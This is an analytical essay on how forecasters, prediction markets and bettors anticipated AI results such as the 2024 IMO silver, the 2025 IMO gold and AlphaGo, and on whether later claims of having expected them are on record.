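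Christiano did not care about open source either, and he accepted proofs in ordinary English as well as in Lean. On the Grand Challenge's chat channel, Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, wrote that Google DeepMind's July 2025 gold was very impressive but probably did not qualify, because the model was proprietary. Another member added that it had not used Lean. Under Christiano's terms, the result was enough for him to concede the bet, even though it did not meet the published rules of the challenge the bet was based on.

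## How did the odds change between the 2024 silver and the 2025 gold?

In early 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave an AI about an 85% chance of winning an olympiad gold by the end of the year. On 12 July, three days before the contest, they gave it 45%. OpenAI announced its gold on 19 July. The odds had fallen because traders changed their minds, partly about what AI could do and partly about what would count as a gold.

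### A $500 bet and a silver medal

In early 2023 a member of LessWrong bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win an olympiad gold by 2026. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI, took the other side. The bettor was acting as if the chance was above 50%, while the best-known forecasts for 2025 ran from 2.3% to 16%. The terms followed a Metaculus question, except that a closed-source AI would also count. The AI had to win on the most recent contest, so that it could not have trained on the problems. One reader put the chance at 30–35% for an AI that had not trained on older contest problems either. Others called it ridiculous to rule out the older problems, because human contestants work through them too.

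*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agreed to adjudicate the bet, reproduces a list of median predicted dates for an AI winning gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The list names no platform, though it fits the Metaculus median of 2039 from November 2021. The largest revision in the list came two years before any AI reached a medal score.

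In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which could solve hard olympiad geometry problems but nothing else. It may have contributed to the two-year shift in the median between July 2023 and July 2024, but yearly figures can't separate its effect from that of DeepMind's next result.

On 25 July 2024, DeepMind announced that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that month's six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. According to notes on Manifold's price chart, the price jumped 20 percentage points when an article, soon withdrawn, leaked the news, and 30 on the announcement. One reader quoted the price afterwards as 69%. The price before the leak was therefore about 20% if the two jumps were separate, but may have been nearer 40% if they partly count the same rise.

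The silver did not meet contest conditions. As the programmer Simon Willison noted when he compared the two years, people first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Some readers also suspected that the Lean version had given away answers that contestants must find for themselves. The Lean version of problem 6 contained the number the question asked for. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who assessed the solutions for DeepMind, explained that the system had found the number itself. It generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and worked on a shortlist.

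The main obstacles left were therefore the time limit and combinatorics, the subject of both problems the systems failed to solve. In autumn 2024, after OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, traders on Manifold had standing offers of 10,000 units of play money on both sides, at 70% for yes and 72% for no. The price passed 80% after OpenAI announced a successor, o3. One trader called this "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

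### Why the price halved before the contest

Manifold had a second market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, with tighter rules. It covered only the 2025 contest, the AI had to keep to the contestants' time limits, and laboratories had until 20 August to report a result. Its price also fell steadily through spring and early summer.

| Date | Market | Money | Chance of yes |
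|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Manifold, any olympiad by end of 2025 | Play | 69% |
| Autumn 2024 | Same | Play | 70–72% |
| Early 2025 | Same | Play | 81–85% |
| Spring 2025 | Same | Play | 82% |
| Spring 2025 | Manifold, 2025 contest only | Play | 69% |
| About April 2025 | Kalshi | Real | 30% |
| 24 May 2025 | Manifold, 2025 contest only | Play | 51% |
| 1 July 2025 | Same | Play | 44% |
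| 9 July 2025 | Same | Play | 38% |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold, any olympiad by end of 2025 | Play | 45% |

The approaching deadline can't explain this drop, because the only contest left was in July, but traders did have new evidence. In March 2025 researchers tested the leading public language models on that year's USAMO, the American contest that helps select the national team, and every model scored below 5%. Google's newer Gemini 2.5 reached about 25% in a test on 2 April, but a trader hinted that it might have seen the answers, since the contest was by then two weeks old.

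Another trader on Manifold gave a better explanation of the low scores. Labs trained these models mostly on problems with short answers, which a model can get right through a shortcut or luck. The USAMO awards points for the whole proof. A model could therefore do very well on short-answer tests and poorly on proof-based ones.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, made the most careful forecast. Just before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), he judged that the best public models could solve two of the six USAMO problems. Google had said that an unreleased mode called Deep Think could solve a third problem. He also ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times on a combinatorics problem from the 2024 olympiad, and it failed every time.

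Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result, and expected it to succeed by working through many cases, without any striking idea. He thought there was a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which is short of gold. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a truly creative solution.

Burnham's 70% is much higher than the 38% on Manifold the same week, but he and the traders may have agreed about AlphaProof. Google had published very little about it for a year, which surprised Burnham because there had been other contests to enter. If traders shared his 70% and ignored every other laboratory, the 38% price implies they saw about a 54% chance that Google would report a run that met the rules. Most of the fall in the price since spring could then reflect doubt about whether Google would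 enter.

After the contest, MathArena, an independent project that has people mark models' proofs, tested the public models on the new problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31%, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 11.9%. According to Mowshowitz, people were citing these results against AI seven hours before OpenAI's announcement.

### The gold, and who marked it

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each scored 35 points by solving the same five problems, and both missed problem 6. They worked in ordinary English, within the two 4.5-hour sessions and without tools or internet access, whereas the 2024 silver-medal result relied on Lean and on three-day runs. Seventy-two of the 630 human contestants also won gold (Marcus, 2025, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*).

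The three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs separately, and OpenAI counted a score only when all three agreed. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the marks. Both companies published their proofs, so outsiders could check OpenAI's score. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, found DeepMind's proofs polished enough for a textbook. He thought OpenAI's proofs read like an informal talk by somebody out of practice who keeps muttering that they are on the right track.

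Nobody outside the companies could check how general the systems were. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the model had reached this level through general-purpose training and more computing time per question, without methods specific to the olympiad. DeepMind acknowledged training its version of Gemini on theorem-proving data, giving it good solutions to earlier problems and adding general hints on how to approach the contest. OpenAI's claim is therefore more important if true, but the company offered little evidence for it beyond the proofs.

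The companies also disagreed about when to announce. On 16 July, representatives of the laboratories working with the olympiad, which did not include OpenAI, met its organisers and agreed to wait until 28 July. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier. He said an IMO board member later asked OpenAI only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it did. A coordinator for problem 6 reported that the jury and coordinators generally thought OpenAI's early announcement "rude and inappropriate". Google received permission to publish on Monday 21 July.

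Brown also wrote that the result "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". He wrote this on the day of the announcement, when he had an interest in making the result sound dramatic. But it fits his description of the techniques as recently developed, and of Wei's group as a small team working on an idea that few colleagues had believed in.

### What mathematicians and sceptics said that week

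The mathematician Terence Tao, a former olympiad gold medallist, declined to comment on any self-reported score whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. He gave the example of a team of students whose leader might give them several days per question, rewrite the problems in an easier form, let all six work together, submit only the best of their answers, or quietly withdraw them if they did badly. Students who might miss a bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these conditions. His objection applied mainly to comparisons between AI systems, and between AI systems and people, and did not imply that the proofs were wrong.

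Daniel Litt, a mathematician who called the gold "obviously immensely impressive", thought it showed little about research. In a comment that Willison republished on 21 July, he pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. According to its abstract, *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reported similar caution in *New Scientist*, with some mathematicians worried about how little the companies had revealed.

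Marcus pointed out that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's system of the year before. He wrote that people assumed the new model was far more general but had seen no direct evidence of that. He was right about the evidence available that week. But the margin was a full problem, and the 2025 systems had hours to work, while the 2024 systems had taken days.

Several people who followed the subject closely were much less surprised by the medal than by the kind of system that won it. In *TheBayesian's Shortform* (2025), a Manifold trader wrote that a gold for Google "is not surprising", because the problems were unusually easy and the 2024 system might have managed it. The trader was "pretty surprised" that a general language model had won gold in the way OpenAI described.

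Burnham had grouped problem 3 with problem 6 and creative solutions and given them 5%. When a language model solved problem 3, his surprise was 4.3 bits, compared with 1.2 bits for the Manifold traders who had given the medal 45%. Burnham admitted that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon, though he noted that over 15% of contestants had solved problem 3, the highest share for any third problem in ten years. By August he was even less impressed. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), he argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

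### Which gold counted?

Traders had argued about the rules for a year before an AI won gold. Manifold's older market depended on the judgment of Christiano or Yudkowsky, and only Christiano required an AI "built before the IMO". The market's creator, Austin, said he would pay out if either man confirmed a success, even if the other disagreed.

This difference became urgent after o3 came out. A trader called AdamK wanted someone to run o3 on the 2024 problems and thought a gold should settle the matter, provided the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman replied that o3 did not exist before the 2024 contest, and bet 10,000 units on no. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. His ruling removed one way to reach yes and may have contributed to the later fall in price.

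By 12 July 2025 Christiano had posted terms on Manifold. He kept the Grand Challenge's time limits and its rule against partial credit. "Built" meant that the software was written, the computers were in place and somebody had chosen the settings before the contest. A company could let its system write many candidate proofs and pick one, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and give the company the benefit of the doubt about late changes if it ran the system within a week. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected four years earlier.

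Both golds fit these terms, including OpenAI's self-marked one, so Yudkowsky won the one bit of credit. Mowshowitz called the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. But Christiano had forecast that event separately, at 4%. He was right about it and lost 0.06 bits on the forecast, while Yudkowsky had given no figure to compare. Christiano had also said in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problems would change his views in the same direction, but by less. The $500 bet with Vassar allowed closed-source systems and required the latest contest, so the LessWrong member won.

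Real-money markets had different rules. A yes contract on Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* cost 30 cents in about April. The outcome depended on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds the AIMO, a prize for openly shared mathematical AI. Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, relied on the Grand Challenge and the AIMO. Neither 2025 gold met the Grand Challenge's rules on open source and Lean.

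A Manifold trader had noticed the gap in the spring, when the odds were around 30% on real-money markets and about 70% on Manifold. Another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If both groups thought some kind of gold was 70% likely, the real-money traders were giving such a gold about a 43% chance of satisfying the named bodies. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and about $1 million of bets on the question. The traders were right to be cautious, because around the deadline, almost six months after two companies had announced golds, buyers were paying 99.9 cents for a share that paid a dollar if no AI had won. That final price reflected the market's conditions for a win rather than a forecast of AI's ability.

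Manifold briefly offered a version of its older market with cash prizes, but staff closed it because the resolution rules were too loose. They appear to have cancelled it on 9 December 2024, so some copies of the page are labelled "Resolved N/A" above a discussion that continues into 2025.

A last group of bets concerned publicly available models. On Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, nine traders had put the chance at 12% on 4 July. Within a week of the contest, a paper claimed gold-level results from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with elaborate prompting. However, the model had received small hints on problems 1 and 2, and the paper did not mention time limits. The creator of a similar market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved it to no on 29 July. He argued that people who already know the solutions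 will nudge a model towards them, on purpose or not. He promised that if the same prompts and models also came close to gold at the 2026 olympiad, he would give yes bettors twice what they would have won.

### The 2026 contest

Companies reported perfect scores of 42 at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. The main account is an unsourced, apparently machine-written summary on the page of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. According to the summary, official graders verified perfect scores by Huawei's Celia and a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, and independent testers obtained 42 points from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The claim of official grading needs confirmation from the organisers before anyone relies on it.

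If the scores are right, in one year AI systems went from failing the hardest problem to solving all six. By 23 August 2026, bettors had traded about $10,000 on the Polymarket question, a hundredth of the 2025 total. Part of the drop may come from the unchanged rules, which had already denied a payout to people who were right about the 2025 golds.

The price also fell when a measure of ability should have risen. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows a yes share at 82 cents in June, before the contest, though some of the trades totalled less than a dollar. In late August, after the reported perfect scores, a share cost between 15 and 22 cents. The summary on the page attributes the fall to the rule that only school students may enter. A simpler explanation is that the Grand Challenge and the AIMO had again not declared a winner, and traders had stopped expecting them to.

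## Did those who called the results expected say so beforehand?

Several people who later called AlphaGo, GPT-3 or the olympiad gold unsurprising had made public statements beforehand. A claim to have expected the result is on record if the person had forecast it, partly on record if the earlier statement covered only some of it, and contradicted if the person had said the opposite. Sometimes no earlier statement turns up, which proves little, because people make many of their forecasts in conversation.

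Thinking that something might happen is also different from expecting it. Someone who in 2021 gave the olympiad gold a 16% chance made a better forecast than someone who gave it 2%, but both thought it would probably not happen.

### The people who "had predicted it all along"

Gwern accused other researchers of hindsight bias in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written around the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper. He wrote that half a year after the paper appeared, researchers were claiming that "they had predicted it all along" and that anyone could have got the result by extrapolating. By 2022, he complained, people dismissed the success of ever larger models as "just 'engineering'" and asked who could ever have doubted it.

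He names none of these researchers, so nobody can check the charge against anyone's record. His memory of the reaction to GPT-3 in May 2020 also seems to have become more negative over time. In 2022 he wrote that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", the title of nostalgebraist's post, "was the consensus". In 2020 he had mostly complained that researchers showed little interest, and LessWrong readers had given nostalgebraist's post more downvotes than his earlier ones.

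Gwern heard two claims about GPT-3, and they need different evidence. Researchers who say they predicted it should be able to produce a forecast. Those who call it mere engineering are saying that it had to happen, and may never have forecast anything. Their claim depends on whether the trends of the time supported it.

Gwern also mentioned a surprise that nobody claims to have foreseen. Around 2020, diffusion began to displace older techniques for generating images, and he had not seen anyone try to explain why people should have expected it. This fits Roese and Vohs's point that a surprising outcome leads to hindsight bias only once people have a coherent explanation for it. GPT-3, by contrast, was easy to explain because it was a much larger version of a model people already knew.

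Nostalgebraist replied to dxu that he would have expected roughly the scores OpenAI reported, but no earlier forecast supports this. He later withdrew his claim that everyone already knew what large transformers could do.

OpenAI's own researchers have a better case. Ten of them published the scaling formula in January 2020, and they could fairly say they had expected a model of GPT-3's size to predict text better than smaller ones. But they gave no date or probability, and they didn't forecast the success of few-shot learning, which impressed people most.

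Daniel Kokotajlo had cited the GPT-2 paper's prediction about larger versions against nostalgebraist. That prediction was earlier still, but it was so broad that almost any improvement would have confirmed it.

Christiano said in November 2021 that he had found things like AlphaGo and GPT-3 "not that surprising". By then AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol was more than five years old and the GPT-3 paper was 18 months old. Without a forecast from before each event, his remark is evidence only of how he remembered his reaction. He used the same sense of what would surprise him to make his first estimate for an olympiad gold, which he doubled within days. That poor estimate does not show that he misremembered his reactions to AlphaGo and GPT-3, but it is the only one of the three judgments with a number that others can check.

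### AlphaGo after the match

People who had made public forecasts about Go, such as Hut and Coulom, were fairly candid when AlphaGo proved them wrong. Hassabis had the best grounds for saying he had expected the result, because his forecast of "about 2016" had been on a public forum since February 2015. The forecast gave a date and, as Matthews read it, a level of play, but no probability.

In 2021 a participant in an online discussion described how the mood of a whole community had changed. The participant's self-described "hazy recollection" was that some people began to think a computer would win when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and that everyone agreed once it had beaten Lee. The October date can't be right for outsiders, because DeepMind kept that match secret until 27 January 2016. With the date corrected, the account fits the record well, which shows people expecting AlphaGo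 to win only after the Fan Hui news. Crowds on the platforms favoured it from early February.

### Who expected the olympiad gold before the markets did?

Soon after OpenAI announced its result, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) wrote that the headline result was "obviously going to happen, not an update for anyone paying attention". Another objected that "obviously going to happen" is very different from happening at this time and at this company. The second commenter had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would win gold first, and pointed out that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% just before the news.

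The first commenter replied that the market had earlier been at around 85%, but conceded that many people had not expected a gold within the next few months. The exact timing mattered little to the commenter, who expected language models to be able to solve hard problems with routine techniques and thought that when they would do so depended mostly on developers' priorities and skill. This was a claim that a gold had to come eventually, so a gold in 2027 would have confirmed it just as well.

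But the same commenter appears to have bet on Manifold that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, and reported a profit of 106 units of play money on shares bought at "something like 20%". A share bought at 20% pays five times its price if the answer is yes, so the stake was about 27 units. A price near 20% fits the period before the silver medal of July 2024, so the commenter probably bought before most traders agreed. The bet is a real record of a prediction with a specific event and deadline, but it only shows that the commenter thought the chance was above 20%, which is far from thinking the result obvious.

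Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar claim with less evidence. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast recorded after the contest, he recalled offering a colleague a bet on gold about two months beforehand. The colleague thought there was "really no chance" and would gladly have taken two-to-one odds against the model, but refused because he thought it would be "bad vibes" to bet against the team.

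The bet would have made a good record, but it would not have shown that Brown thought a gold likely, because at those odds he would have made money on average if the chance of a gold was above a third. Around the same time, traders on Manifold's market for the 2025 contest put the chance at 51%. Brown may well have thought it was higher than a third, but no dated figure shows his estimate.

His two teammates remembered less confidence. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said they felt they had "a strong shot" but that success was not certain. Sheryl Hsu said that a month or two before the contest, the model seemed to need quite a bit of improvement. All three gave these accounts after winning, so Wei's and Hsu's are a little more credible for being modest.

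The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, also recalled that the slides included an olympiad gold when Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to Sequoia in 2021, and that it had seemed "really far away" to her. If she remembers correctly, OpenAI's leadership named the goal four years before it was reached. But a goal in an investor pitch is something a company hopes to do, and she mentioned no date or probability.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI left the most detailed record. One reader in the LessWrong thread called his article from just before the contest "so prescient", while another concluded from it that the result was "entirely unexpected". Each was partly right. Burnham had written that if the contest contained at most one hard combinatorics problem, Google's AlphaProof might win gold by grinding through the rest, and that this would make headlines without showing much new ability. The contest fit that description,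 but the systems that won gold were language models, and he had given those only a 5% chance of solving problem 3 or 6 or finding a truly creative solution.

Burnham's August article for Epoch AI found no new ability behind the gold. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Google had already reported in May that its Deep Think mode had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad. Burnham added that he had written in March that some public models had most of what they needed for that problem, and that small improvements would probably be enough.

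Burnham had argued before the result that a gold might show little. He made the argument in July about a different system, and he had public evidence for extending it to language models. His 5% estimate may also have been reasonable. A commenter used Chen's ratings to calculate that problem 3 had about an 8% chance of being as easy as it was in 2025. If language models had little hope against a normal problem 3, their chance depended mostly on getting an unusually easy one. Burnham had stated part of his later view beforehand, because he foresaw how a gold could show little but not which kind of system would win it.

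TheBayesian called Google's gold unsurprising because the problems were unusually easy, which nobody outside the contest could have known before 15 July. That is a sensible judgment about how much to learn from the result, but not a claim to have predicted it. One LessWrong commenter went further and wrote that OpenAI's score was what he would have expected from simply training bigger models harder, though he gave no earlier forecast.

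Elon Musk called the 2025 IMO gold "already borderline trivial for AI". *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* pointed out that his own company's Grok 4 had just scored 11.9%. That score contradicts his claim, whatever he had forecast earlier.

Some people raised the possibility of an AI olympiad gold years before market odds reflected it, though few of them called it likely. In 2021 Yudkowsky named the ability, the deadline and a probability of 16%, so he took the possibility more seriously than most forecasters did. But people who say he expected the gold are wrong, because at 16% he thought it about five times as likely not to happen. In February 2022 a reader of Christiano's post stated "for posterity" that he would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, which put him on record at 16% or more.

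Gwern wrote in spring 2022 that automated theorem proving "may be near a phase transition", citing a solution to an olympiad problem among other things. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* lists this under "wildcards" for the next two years, introduced with "Perhaps math?". DeepMind's geometry program came out within those two years, and the company's silver medal came about two months after they ended. Gwern picked the right field and nearly the right time, but did not mention a medal or give a probability.

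The LessWrong member who bet $500 on a gold at even odds in early 2023 went further than any of them. That was about a year and a half before the silver medal in July 2024 raised the Manifold price to 69%. The market already rated a gold likely by then, so anyone who first did so later was agreeing with it.

| Who | Later claim | Earlier record | What the record named | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
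| Nostalgebraist, 2020 | He would have expected GPT-3's scores | None given when challenged | Nothing | No record found |
| OpenAI's scaling researchers, 2020 | It was "plausible" that learning from prompts would improve with size | January 2020 formula | Text-prediction error, without a date or probability | Partly on record |
| Christiano, 2021 | AlphaGo and GPT-3 were "not that surprising" | None cited with the remark | Nothing | Cannot be checked |
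| LessWrong commenter, 2025 | The gold was "obviously going to happen" | Manifold bet at about 20% | Event and deadline; a chance above 20% | Partly on record |
| Noam Brown, 2025 | He was willing to bet on gold | A bet that his colleague declined | Event and year; a chance above a third | No record found |
| Burnham, August 2025 | The gold required no new ability | July 2025 article | AlphaProof gold at 70% if Google reported a result; 5% for a language model solving problem 3 or 6 | Partly on record |

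### Remembering more surprise than there was

People can also remember a result as more surprising than it was. In his 2021 exchanges with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a case in which good forecasters had missed a jump in AI progress. He said that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed with them.

A reader looked up the platforms, found that both crowds had given AlphaGo about a 65% chance, and called the claim false. The reader thought the error mattered because much of Yudkowsky's argument relied on AlphaGo having been a surprise. The reader argued that if the superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust the forecasters a little more and him a little less.

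Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only superforecasters, and that neither site was restricted to them. He admitted that his memory "is not great in general", but said he would be surprised to have got this so wrong, because he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do the same. As an example, he linked to Jean-Pierre's forecast on Good Judgment Open. He said he might have read it at the time, but that this could be a false memory.

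The example only partly supports him. Jean-Pierre was a superforecaster who expected AlphaGo to lose, but he never put its chance of winning as high as 20%. He had also told WJK not to copy his forecast, because his own scores since New Year had been "awful" compared with the crowd's. WJK had mentioned other forecasters who gave AlphaGo a chance of 60% or more.

The reader's figures do not refute what Yudkowsky said he meant either. If a tenth of the people on Good Judgment Open were superforecasters who averaged 20%, and the site simply averaged everyone's forecasts, the others would have needed to average only 70% for the total to reach 65%. The crowd figure is therefore compatible with almost anything a small group within it believed. The reader accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a subset, but added that the Metaculus chart showed more than 80% of forecasters above 20%.

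The reader established that the crowds on the two sites had favoured AlphaGo before the match, but Yudkowsky established that at least one superforecaster had not. There is no record that superforecasters as a group gave AlphaGo a 20% chance, and only their own forecasts from February and March 2016 could provide one. Most people would take the original claim to mean that the forecasting community thought AlphaGo was unlikely to win, and the forecasts on the two sites contradict that.

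Another participant wondered whether the 20% came from the other Metaculus question, on whether a program would beat a professional in 2016. The forecast on that question had been near 20% before the news about Fan Hui. The participant thought that mixing up the two matches would hardly affect Yudkowsky's argument, since forecasters had still been surprised. Someone replied that a low chance for 2016 alone did not mean people thought a breakthrough was far off.

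The numbers partly support the participant's defence. A forecast of 20% would have meant 2.3 bits of surprise when AlphaGo won. That is far more than the platform crowds' surprise at the match, but close to Metaculus's 1.9 bits at the January news. If Yudkowsky confused the two questions, he remembered nearly the right amount of surprise but attached it to the wrong event and the wrong group. But he had been talking about February 2016, after the Fan Hui news, so the confusion remains a guess. His own bet is a simpler explanation, because losing money on a forecast would have made him more likely to remember the forecasters who agreed with him.

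The olympiad gold has produced milder exaggerations. Noam Brown announced it as "a milestone that many considered years away". That fits forecasts from 2021 and 2022, when even the domain experts in the XPT gave a gold by 2025 less than a 10% chance. It fits 2025 badly, because a year before the result the median predicted date was 2026, and that winter traders put the chance at about 85%. The phrase is fairer to what Brown was announcing, a gold by a general language model, which fewer people had expected. Mowshowitz wrote that a gold had been "unlikely" according to prediction markets, which was narrowly true on Manifold, where two markets put the chance at 45% and 38%.

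Alexander Wei cited the oldest forecast. When he announced OpenAI's result in July 2025, he recalled that his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by that month. He had predicted that the best system would correctly answer 30% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and "thought everyone else was too optimistic".

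Steinhardt's own account, *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), confirms much of the setting. In August 2021 his research group launched a contest in which forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the crowd predicted 12.7% for 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the prediction for 2025 surprised him by being so high, so Wei was not alone in finding other people too optimistic.

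Wei's 30% does not appear there. Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that he had no predictions registered in advance by machine-learning researchers, so he used his own published surprise instead. Wei may have given his number informally. Records confirm his recollection of the exercise, the deadline and the more optimistic crowd, but there is only his word for the 30%.

One reason to believe the figure anyway is that the outcome was far above 30%, so ordinary hindsight bias would have made Wei remember a higher number. But a low starting point also made the gold look more impressive on the day he announced it. If the figure is right, his forecast was overtaken very quickly. On 30 June 2022 a new system scored 50.3% on MATH, which passed Wei's figure and fulfilled the crowd's forecast for 2025 three years early.

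The forecasters in that contest could less easily misremember their predictions because the numbers were public. Eli Lifland, who had published his, pointed out in the comments that Steinhardt had reproduced the chart for the wrong question. He supplied the right one and said it was no more flattering. He called his forecast "quite poor" and thought that 50.3% would very likely have been beyond his 95th percentile even if the entry form had been better. Another commenter argued that forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80%, but added that this was "posthoc" and that he had made no such prediction himself.

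Wei also told Sequoia Capital about a later underestimate. Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win an olympiad gold, and Wei thought 2025 was "really unlikely". He gave no number, and there is no document of the conversation that others can check.

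## Could trend lines have predicted AlphaGo and GPT-3?

People who argue that AlphaGo or GPT-3 had to happen usually point to a graph of earlier progress on which the new result lies near the trend line. Such a graph can show that the result was predictable, but only if someone could have drawn it beforehand, using the same measure, and read off roughly the right date. Even then, it isn't evidence that anyone expected the result.

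### Go programs before AlphaGo

Much of the data for Go was public before AlphaGo. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out almost two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. It found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone, or one amateur dan, a year for three decades.

Progress was much less regular from one year to the next. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go contest, could play for prizes against strong players in their early teens, with a head start in stones. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another period it did not change for three years. On the Go server KGS, a version of the program Zen improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. The older data are weaker because programs seldom entered human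 tournaments and so had no reliable ratings.

Grace also estimated, from the effect of doubling a Go program's computing power, that faster computers accounted for around half of the progress. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program without the extra power, and doublings added less as programs got stronger.

### Allowing for DeepMind's computers

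On 8 March 2016, the day before Lee Sedol's first game, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, published Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Brundage, who had been studying how to model AI progress, thought AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was impressive but less sudden than it looked, because people were comparing AlphaGo with programs that one or two developers had written and run on much smaller computers.

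Brundage's main evidence was DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, its rating was around 2,200, which is amateur strength and only slightly above the best rival programs. With 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, its rating was well over 3,000, which is professional strength. Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although Facebook's ran on 64 graphics chips.

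AlphaGo gained almost 1,000 points going from one graphics chip to 280, which is about eight doublings. That works out to about 120 points per doubling, close to Grace's figure for older programs. If chips double in speed every two years, a single machine would have needed about 16 years to catch up with the large cluster, a wait DeepMind avoided by using more machines.

Brundage made similar allowances for people and data. Between 15 and 20 people built AlphaGo, and it learned from a large collection of human games on KGS. He thought it might not have become so strong without them. DeepMind later showed that such strength didn't require human games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that a version trained only by playing against itself appeared in October 2017. It won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked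 player, that May.

These allowances help explain the jump, but a forecaster in 2014 could have used them only by guessing that a rich company would take up Go. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips had been trying to build such a system. He expected future breakthroughs to come from similarly neglected areas. Christiano thought that AlphaGo could jump ahead because so few people were investing in the problem, and that better-funded fields would progress more smoothly.

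A few people did make that guess, according to Brundage. He reported that experts at a meeting on game AI about a year before his essay had generally agreed that an effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress in Go. He had also asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Both accounts are recollections that Brundage wrote down after the Fan Hui news.

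Hiroshi Yamashita, one of the programmers who had welcomed DeepMind's network in 2014, used the trend up to 2011 to predict a superhuman program within four years. He was one year too early, which was closer than any of the "ten years" predictions. But Brundage noted that progress then slowed, so if Yamashita had updated his trend line in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate.

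Brundage also made his own projection for the match with Lee. DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's ratings at two seconds a move. Brundage estimated its rating at about five minutes a move, 150 times as long or about seven doublings, by assuming that extra time would help as much as extra graphics chips had. This gave a rating near Lee's 3,500. He also knew that DeepMind was improving the program, and concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

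The projection assumed that each doubling would add as much as the last, which Grace's data make doubtful. Gains were already shrinking on DeepMind's largest machines, where the last 100 or so graphics chips, about two-thirds of a doubling, added only 28 points, or roughly 43 per doubling. At that rate, seven doublings would take AlphaGo from 3,168 to about 3,480, almost level with Lee, but any further decline would have left it behind him. Because DeepMind also changed the program, the 4–1 result can't show whether extra thinking time alone would have been enough.

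### How large was the jump?

AI Impacts, which studies the history of technological progress, measures a sudden jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years, in 2008. By the same measure, AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs equalled three or four years of progress.

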